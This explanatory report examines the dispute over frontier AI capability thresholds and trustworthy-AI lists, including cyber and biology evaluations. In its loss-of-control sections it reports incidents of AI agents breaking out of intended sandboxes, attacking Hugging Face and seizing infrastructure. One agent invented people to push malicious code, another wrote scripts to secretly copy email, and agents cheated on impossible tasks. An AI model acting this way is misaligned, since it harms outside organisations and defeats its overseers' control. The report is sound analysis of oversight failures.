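# The dispute over AI capability thresholds and trustworthy-AI lists

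## What are the two kinds of rule, and what does each side object to?

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer of an AI model must add stronger safeguards or stop. A trustworthiness list is a guideline, standard or law that names properties an AI system should have, such as fairness, transparency and robustness. Companies and public bodies have adopted both kinds of rule, and critics have objected to them for opposite reasons.

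Scholars of AI ethics object to the thresholds. Their main concern is present harm, the damage that deployed AI systems are already doing to identifiable people or groups. Many regard the thresholds as rules written by the companies that must obey them, for disasters that have not happened. AI safety researchers object to the lists. They worry about catastrophic risk (the possibility of very large and sudden harm, such as mass casualties) and loss of control (when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system). Many think a list of good properties is too loose to prevent either.

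### How a threshold policy works

Capability thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer that adopts them publishes a plan, known as a threshold policy or frontier safety policy. Anthropic calls its plan a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company plan appeared that September. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to the latest edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR found capability thresholds in nine of the plans, all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Because METR is describing its own idea, the survey is better evidence of what companies have written than of how well the plans work.

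The procedure has four steps. First, the developer names a danger and writes a threat model, which describes a plausible path from something an AI model can do to very large harm. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are the usual examples. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five tests for a risk to qualify: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (roughly, impossible without the model) and either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm that people already suffer without advanced AI would fail the "net new" test, however bad it was.

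Next, the developer defines the danger as a level of ability. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a dangerous task with an AI model than with the tools available without it. OpenAI has two levels, and a model reaches the lower one, "High", in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. In the version of its policy that METR surveyed, Anthropic based its lower level on help to people with an undergraduate science degree and its upper level on help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

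These levels measure ability, whereas a risk threshold would set a probability and a size of damage above which someone must act. The companies say they want to keep risk "acceptable", but METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its survey that there is no consensus on what level is acceptable. So the companies use levels of ability in place of an agreed limit on harm.

The third step is testing, which developers do before release and often during training and after release. A half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is, so the testers have to try to draw out everything the model can do. METR found a commitment to do this in seven of the twelve plans, and some timetable for testing in nine.

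In the last step, the developer responds by tightening security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and restricting what users can do with it. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer halts release or development. Nine of the twelve companies stated conditions for halting a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development itself. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well, whether or not it plans to release the model.

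OpenAI followed much of this procedure publicly in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model in preparation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is at that level if it can find unknown flaws in secure software on its own, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. The finding was preliminary, but OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. An uncertain test result was enough to trigger a response, as the threshold's designers intended.

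Eleven days later the company disclosed that it was rewriting the framework itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the decision to models approaching or reaching the critical levels that OpenAI had imagined in a document mostly from 2023. Such rewrites are routine, and all twelve companies in METR's survey reserved the right to update their plans. Google DeepMind (2025), in a notice that it extended in April 2026, added a tier called "tracked capability levels" to its own. But they also allow a company to change its rules just when those rules begin to constrain it.

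Lawmakers have since taken up the idea, and METR reproduces two of the provisions. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Under both provisions, the developer decides where to set the thresholds or tiers.

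### How a trustworthiness list works

The best-known European list came out on 8 April 2019, when a group of experts whom the European Commission had appointed presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines run to 41 pages. As IRIS Merlin, a European database of legal summaries, recounts, the experts began from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, explicability) and derived seven requirements from them:

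- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone properly oversees the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and there is a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and looks after its quality, its integrity and who has access to it.
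- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and can get an explanation of its decisions that suits them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system is free of unfair bias and accessible to people with disabilities, and its makers involve those with a stake in it.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits all human beings, including future generations, and its makers take the environment and other living beings into account.
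- Accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the algorithms and data, and people can obtain redress.

An organisation uses such a list by turning each property into questions about a particular system. A bank that wants a model to screen loan applications, for example, would ask who can overrule the model, whether applicants know that a model is involved, whether it rejects one group more often than another without good reason, and where rejected applicants can complain. In July 2020 the expert group published a finished set of questions, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. The European Commission describes it as a self-assessment checklist, so the bank would be assessing its own model. The Commission also says the seven requirements guided its later legislation on AI.

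The American counterpart is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, wrote for voluntary use by organisations of any size in any sector. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, including control of harmful bias. Validity and reliability are the base for the rest, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy in any other respect. Accountability and transparency relate to all the others.

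The two lists overlap a good deal, but each has top-level items that the other lacks. The European experts made human oversight and the good of society and the environment requirements in their own right. NIST gave explanation its own heading and put the ability to shut down or modify a misbehaving system under safety. NIST also goes further on conflicts between the properties. When data are sparse, for instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which in turn affects how fairly it treats people. If our bank has few records for some group of applicants, it may have to choose between protecting those records and judging the applicants well. NIST advises that analysis can show such a trade-off and its size, but that the choice depends on the values at play. It leaves both the measures and the "precise threshold values" to human judgement, so a trustworthiness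 list can include thresholds, but the organisation using the list picks them.

NIST is also revising its list. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision was still in progress in August 2026.

The most important difference between a threshold policy and a trustworthiness list is that only the policy has a trigger. A developer with a threshold policy watches for a few abilities in a model, and when one appears, a definite consequence should follow. For a bank using a trustworthiness list, all seven properties matter from the start and in every use. The list alone does not specify what must happen if a system has five of them and falls short on two.

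### The two groups of critics

AI ethics and AI safety have different histories. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who saw machines smarter than people as a threat to human survival, and to the engineers who later turned that concern into a technical programme. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and to work on who loses when institutions hand decisions to algorithms.

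Views vary within both groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn in particular against caricaturing every safety researcher as a committed longtermist (someone for whom the far future is a leading moral priority) and ethics researchers as denying that AI is capable of much. Some of the most detailed criticism of threshold policies has come from the safety side. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes OpenAI for not yet having specified what it would do at the Critical level. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejects the company's reasons for taking persuasion off its list of tracked dangers. These critics want the thresholds to be stricter and more complete, whereas the ethics side objects to the choice of thresholds in the first place.

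An early and forceful statement of the present-harm view appeared on 31 March 2023, in reply to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, had published three days before. The letter, which more than 2,000 people had signed, asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but argued that the rest steered discussion towards "imagined" digital minds and addressed none of the harms already under way. They named three: the exploitation of workers and mass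 theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

They also proposed that companies be required to disclose their training data and model architectures, and be held accountable for what their products produce. They said the people most affected, including immigrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output, should have a say in what companies build.

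The statement predates frontier safety policies, though it is often read as an attack on them. It appeared in March 2023, and METR dates the first such policy to September of that year. The four authors were objecting to a way of talking about AI, and to the letter as an example of it. Their statement could not settle whether the same objections apply to a document that requires a company to test for a specific ability and lock the model down if the model has it.

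### How rarely the two groups engage

This dispute has not produced a large literature of criticism and reply. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety, with some of the safety papers taken from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and score it from 1 to 4 on how far it engages with the other field and how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. They used the scores to sort the papers into four modes. Excluding 19 papers for which they had no full text, 95.4% were "disengaged". That left 163 papers. Of these, 72 acknowledged the other side without seriously engaging with it ("coexistence"), 59 worked on the disagreement and looked for common problems ("bridging"), and 32 tried to discredit the other side ("confrontation").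 Twenty-six of the confrontational papers came from the ethics corpus.

To check the model's sorting, the two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's. Agreement was modest at first, with a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores where they found the reasons good, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers had seen the model's arguments by then. The label "disengaged" can also mislead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a refusal to engage, but a paper gets the label simply by not discussing the other field, and someone who writes about bias in credit scoring may have no reason to mention rogue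 AI. The corpus also leaves out social media and the online forums where much of the quarrelling takes place.

Roytburg and Miller studied who co-authors papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard papers that matched a keyword but were about something else. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, they classified those that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They then labeled authors based on their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between people in the same camp.

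If pure authors had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the share would have been roughly half, so the separation is real. But pure authors are a minority, since 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%, were mixed. The headline figure of 83.1% seems to exclude mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller also report within-camp shares of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, which combine to give 83.1% if one leaves out every tie to a mixed author. Classifying authors by keyword is imprecise, because a passing phrase could make an author mixed. The method would also miss people who read each other closely for years without writing a paper together.

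Both studies support the modest claim that researchers in one field seldom discuss the other's arguments in print, and that those who work only in one seldom write with those who work only in the other. Open hostility is rare in the papers. Neither study specifically covers threshold policies or trustworthiness lists, so the objections to them have to come from scattered sources.

### The seven charges

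Four of the charges are against capability thresholds and three against trustworthiness lists.

1. The risks behind capability thresholds are speculative. Companies are guarding against disasters that nobody has observed, on the strength of scenarios.
2. Threshold policies leave out present harms. A model can pass every test in the policy while the people who use it, or on whom others use it, come to harm.
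3. Attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to present harms. This is the distraction hypothesis.
4. Industry writes the threshold policies and polices them.
5. Trustworthiness lists are vague. Words such as "fair" and "transparent" leave so much open that a developer can claim to comply whatever it does.
6. Trustworthiness lists cannot be enforced.
7. Trustworthiness lists miss catastrophe and loss of control. A system could have every property on the list and still be one that nobody should build.

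The DAIR statement makes the first three objections in some form, though against the pause letter, and outlines the fourth by calling for regulation to shape what corporations do. Roytburg and Miller call the third the "distraction argument" and pair it with a "scoping argument" from the other side, which is close to the fifth objection. It holds that calls for justice or inclusivity lack the technical detail an engineer would need. Roytburg and Miller make the seventh objection themselves about UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which in their reading does not engage with long-term catastrophic risks.

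The charges call for different kinds of evidence. The distraction hypothesis is a causal claim, so supporting it requires showing that attention to present harms fell, or grew more slowly, because attention went elsewhere. Reading a policy or a list is mostly enough to find out what it omits. Both sides make nearly the same complaint about enforcement, since NIST's framework is voluntary and so were the first threshold policies. The charge of speculation is more basic than the rest of the case against thresholds, because if the dangers are imaginary, it hardly matters who wrote the rules against them.

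## Are the risks behind capability thresholds speculative?

People who call a risk speculative can mean that the harm has never happened, that nobody can estimate its probability, or that no evidence could ever show the claim to be false. These are separate complaints. Engineers can estimate a new aircraft design's chance of crashing before one has ever crashed, using tests of its parts and the record of similar aircraft. Banking crises have happened many times, but economists still cannot say with much confidence how likely a given country is to have one next year.

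Claims that no evidence could refute are the hardest to defend. If someone predicts that machines will one day escape human control, without specifying when or which machines, they can always reply to a sceptic that the right machine has not arrived yet. An experiment could refute the claim that a particular model doubles a novice's success in the laboratory, and researchers have run a trial of something close to it. Lack of precedent is a much weaker objection than being impossible to refute, since every kind of accident has a first occurrence.

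### Reasoning from imagined futures

The philosopher Seth Lazar set out the usual objections to reasoning about future AI systems, some of them moral, in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Anyone who asks what a very powerful AI system would do to society has to assume that one is coming, which AI companies also want investors to believe. Writers who dwell on the worst outcomes may neglect people whom existing systems harm, and they have little to offer for the likelier futures in which AI changes society permanently without destroying it.

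Other objections concern how much anyone can know about a technology's future effects. Forecasters often infer its social effects from the technology alone, ignoring the institutions and people that use it. Their record is poor, and few of them are held accountable for it. Lazar criticises both sides of the dispute for this mistake, citing the theory that superintelligent AI would end human life whatever the social conditions, and the predictions that "filter bubbles" would inevitably trap internet users and that synthetic media would destroy democracy on its own.

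He proposes that researchers give up unconditional prediction and ask which hazards and opportunities would arise, given today's institutions, if AI systems gained an ability that plausible extensions of current systems might have. He calls the limit of such reasoning the technological horizon. The possible worlds within it are those that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI and the society that will use it. Researchers studying these worlds have real systems they can reason from and change, while hardly any rules constrain what they can imagine beyond the horizon.

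Lazar's best example of useful anticipation comes from AI ethics. Researchers warned early that careless use of machine learning in decisions about people would discriminate against minorities, and he credits those warnings with keeping the harm below what readers of the literature might have feared. He has no measurement of what would have happened without the warnings, so the size of their effect is uncertain. Still, the example is awkward for ethics scholars who object in principle to anticipating harms, because their own field did so.

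Capability thresholds have the conditional form that Lazar recommends. A company that adopts one commits itself to certain safeguards if tests show that its models could help someone build a weapon, so it does not have to forecast that they will. Claims about machines far beyond any existing one are harder to defend in this way. Lazar thinks that even "transformative" AI, which would rapidly change almost every part of society, is within the horizon, because it will probably resemble current systems and arrive in a world much like this one. Both premises are forecasts, and he accepts that reasonable experts disagree about them. His argument therefore gives more support to thresholds for abilities slightly beyond those of current models than to confident claims about superintelligence.

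### Small chances of enormous harm

Another defence holds that a danger can deserve attention even when it is improbable. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. In reply, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the editors had overlooked a basic rule of risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

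The rule follows from expected harm, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. A disaster that would do ten thousand times as much harm as another therefore deserves the same attention if it is one ten-thousandth as likely. Institutions already adjust their standards of proof to how much harm a mistake would do. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks to miss very few real ones, and criminal courts accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid convicting innocent people. On this view, the people who want to set catastrophic risks aside have the heavier burden of proof, and Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to meet it.

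Price also proposes the record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of a danger to the whole species. For comparison, before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

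Critics can reply that nobody has a probability to put into the formula. Price answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. Critics can also raise Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so enormous that even a minute chance of it outweighs the money. If tiny probabilities always count, anyone can justify any demand by making the threat bigger. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general, but thinks it does not apply to AI, because the people raising the alarm include leading scientists and the probabilities they give are far from tiny.

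But those probabilities are imprecise and contested judgements, so they cannot prove that the risk is large. They do show that many informed people are not confident it is small, which is enough to establish Price's point that dismissing the risk outright is reckless.

The "big bang, low bar" argument is not enough to justify any particular precaution. That also depends on how far the precaution would lower the probability of the loss (Δ*p*) and what it would cost (*C*). The precaution is worth taking if Δ*p* × *L*, where *L* is the size of the loss, is greater than *C*. When *p* is unknown, Δ*p* usually is too, and an expensive precaution may carry its own small chance of serious harm. In that case, the argument supports paying for tests, watching for warning signs, and taking precautions that are cheap or would be useful anyway. It does not show that preventing catastrophe should take priority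 over addressing present harms, or that a company should halt development today. Threshold policies fit this reasoning fairly well, because a developer pays for testing first and accepts expensive restrictions only when the results justify them. So far, tests have given more reason for restrictions for some dangers than for others.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence of dangerous ability is strongest for cyberattacks, and much of it comes from outside the companies that build the models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured their hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on isolated expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

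A real attack requires many such skills in sequence, so AISI built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over completely in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026), a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference between 3 and 6. But the later version also completed AISI's other simulated network, an industrial one that the earlier version had failed to complete.

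Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network. They had no staff defending them, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it has network access, but that the results don't show whether it could defeat good defences.

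On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had said in August that it could not rule this out. OpenAI was judging its own product, and a reputation for dangerous power can be good publicity, but the rating also obliged it to restrict what it was selling. The rating would be weak evidence on its own, but AISI's results for another company's model make it easier to believe.

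None of this shows that catastrophe will follow. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are computer scientists who argue that people should treat AI as a normal technology. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), they point out that most cybercriminals use quite simple methods, and that making money from a break-in is a bigger obstacle for them than breaking in. They still regard cyberattack as an urgent risk. They think AI might soon make attacks widespread and that, although nobody can yet be certain, the evidence already justifies action.

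### Biological weapons

In biology, the central claim is that a model could help a novice do laboratory work that used to require training. Models score well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but these tests cannot measure whether a beginner can keep cells alive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim directly, in the largest randomised trial of its kind.

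Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

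Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

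Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a more than twofold improvement. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

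The trial counts against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn beginners into virologists, but it is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are also an imperfect guide to a real attack. The laboratory made the tasks easier by supplying equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. However, the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and many failed to get good answers from it.

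Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025, when the trial was nearly over, and companies have released much more capable models since. Models' success at hacking tasks rose steeply over a similar period, but hacking happens entirely on computers, whereas the trial's participants had to learn manual laboratory skills. Only another trial could show whether people using newer models can turn good answers into good laboratory work.

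### Loss of control in 2026

Until 2026 most evidence about loss of control came from staged experiments. That changed with a series of incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own by operating software. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, so it had reduced the models' usual refusals. It meant to keep the agents in a sandbox, a test environment sealed off from the outside world. But about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety, reported these figures after reading more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI gave them.

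CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) reports that some of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. Over several days up to 13 July, they took files from Hugging Face's systems and exposed credentials that gave access to those systems. Agents had also gained control of some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, but the outside investigators did not assess that episode because OpenAI had not shared data from that period.

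AISI had an incident of its own later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the volunteer in charge to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

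Seventeen of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs. This rate of about one run in five is not a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves in general. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and used what it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also given the agents open internet access, turned off the developers' filters, and in some runs misconfigured the task so that it seemed to have no permitted solution. Yet some agents went beyond what was permitted even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

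These unauthorised actions were serious, but they were not irreversible loss of control, in which people try to stop a system and find that they no longer can. *Off Target*, a March 2026 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the clearest example of such a loss: a model copies itself to outside computers and keeps running there, so its operators lose most of their means of changing it or shutting it down. At AISI, no agent tried to break out of the sandbox, and staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert. The agents had been active since 25 July, three days before that alert, so the failure was in supervision. OpenAI shut down the models involved between 23 and 29 July.

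Some experts call these events loss of control. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* (2026), Russell, a leading computer scientist, applies the term to the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure. The same article gives the definition that a United Nations scientific panel adopted in September: a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for some days, so the term is defensible if it includes failures that people later corrected. It becomes misleading when someone uses such a failure as proof that irreversible loss of control has begun.

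On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed another case, in which one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI was unsure why the agent had written them.

### Negligence or warning?

Critics concerned with present harms mostly accept that the incidents happened but dispute how to describe them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". Quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* (2026), she blamed faulty reward functions, the formulas that score a model's behaviour in training, and said OpenAI had directed the models to do the task and given them the access they needed. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures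 Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, similarly argues that talk of agents "going rogue" blames the breach on their autonomy and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed it. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, makes the same complaint about a popular account in which agents felt frustration and sacrificed themselves for the group.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for negligence in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, using a timeline drawn mainly from OpenAI's own disclosures. On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules, and did not shut it down. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator access to an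 internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these were ordinary failures of safeguards, for which a company can be held legally accountable, and that nothing suggests the agents were beyond control.

Other reporting supports these concerns. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) relays a *New York Times* investigation in which two employees said they had told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible. People on both sides of the dispute hold this view. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes from the safety side, accuses OpenAI of "a total lack of oversight".

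The two sides disagree about whether negligence fully explains the incident. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that in her personal view the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

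Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two. They think OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face with existing methods, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. They also think that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that will need new research as well as ordinary diligence. This is a shift from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they argued that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a model is being developed and tested. They still expect dangerous behaviour to be discovered while it is fairly harmless, and they think the incidents support this view because the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what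 they had done.

Part of the dispute is about terminology. The faulty reward function Khlaaf describes is close to what safety researchers mean by misalignment. CNAS describes one of the main causes of misalignment as a system learning to cheat its reward instead of pursuing the intended goal. Neither description requires the model to have feelings or want freedom, so both accounts can be true of the same event.

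AISI's incident is relevant to the rest of the dispute because its agents misbehaved even though AISI is not a company racing to release a product. But the incident is an imperfect test of what a careful operator could prevent, since AISI had left internet access open, had no live monitoring designed for the purpose, and admitted that it had been slow to reconsider those choices as models improved. Both incidents are consistent with the view that good precautions would be enough for current models, but neither shows that they would be enough for later ones.

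Reading the incident as negligence also weakens the claim that the risks are speculative. If OpenAI was negligent, it should have foreseen a danger that led to real damage at another company. A critic therefore cannot consistently blame executives for such incidents and also call them imaginary.

### How speculative is each danger?

The danger from cyberattacks is no longer speculative for weakly defended systems. Models can carry out such attacks from start to finish in simulation, agents have broken into a real company, and further tests could disprove the claims about their abilities. However, this evidence includes no cyberattack that caused mass casualties or crippled a country, and simulations without defenders cannot show how likely one is. Thresholds for cyber abilities therefore rest on good evidence of ability and a weaker inference about how much harm would follow.

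The biological danger remains speculative in that the case for it rests on written tests and laboratory trials, not on an actual attack. Its probability is also unknown, although the trial gives a rough estimate of one part of it, how much models from mid-2025 helped novices. But the claim can be tested, and the evidence went against its strongest form, that those models made complex virology easy for beginners. Uncertainty about newer models justifies continued testing and a threshold, but there is not enough evidence to say that a novice with a chatbot can already make a biological weapon.

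Whether loss of control is speculative depends on the kind. AI agents have repeatedly acted without authorisation, but it is unclear how often they do so outside tests and how much damage they could cause. Irreversible loss of control has not happened, and nobody has a well-founded probability for it. A developer can test whether a particular model can copy itself out of a specified system and keep running despite specified defences, but the prediction that some future superintelligence will do so can't be tested until its defenders say what would count as evidence against it.

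## Do threshold policies leave out present harms?

A threshold based on good evidence can still do nothing for people whom a model harms in ways the threshold does not cover. Ethics scholars think this is usually the case. They say the policies guard against weapons and runaway machines but do not mention discrimination, fraud or dependence on chatbots. Anyone can check most of this criticism by reading the policies.

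### The dangers that the policies name

METR's survey of December 2025 lists the dangers that each of the twelve company policies covers. Sorted by danger, the list looks like this:

| Danger | Policies that name it |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 (all but Cohere) |
| Cyberattack | 10 (all but Naver and Cohere, though Cohere lists malware) |
| Automated AI research | 6 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI) |
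| Loss of control, misalignment or self-replication | 4 (Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, xAI) |
| Manipulation | 2 (Google DeepMind, NVIDIA) |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 (Cohere, NVIDIA) |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 (Cohere) |

Newer versions have not changed the pattern much. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force in its current version since 8 July, has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. It uses the term "catastrophic risk" only for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Google DeepMind updated its policy in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, the policy covers weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated research and misalignment.

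Cohere and NVIDIA are the exceptions. METR notes that both emphasise risks in particular domains instead of concentrating on catastrophe. Cohere lists outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination "at-scale". But their policies and Naver's are the only three without capability thresholds, so no policy with thresholds lists discrimination.

A few present harms appear in policies with thresholds. One of Meta's cyber outcomes is widespread economic damage from scams. A model would reach it by running a long confidence fraud from start to finish for much less than criminals now pay, and people already lose their savings to such frauds. xAI mentions a test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and classes it under loss of control. The charge that threshold policies leave out present harms is therefore largely right, but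 the policies do include some.

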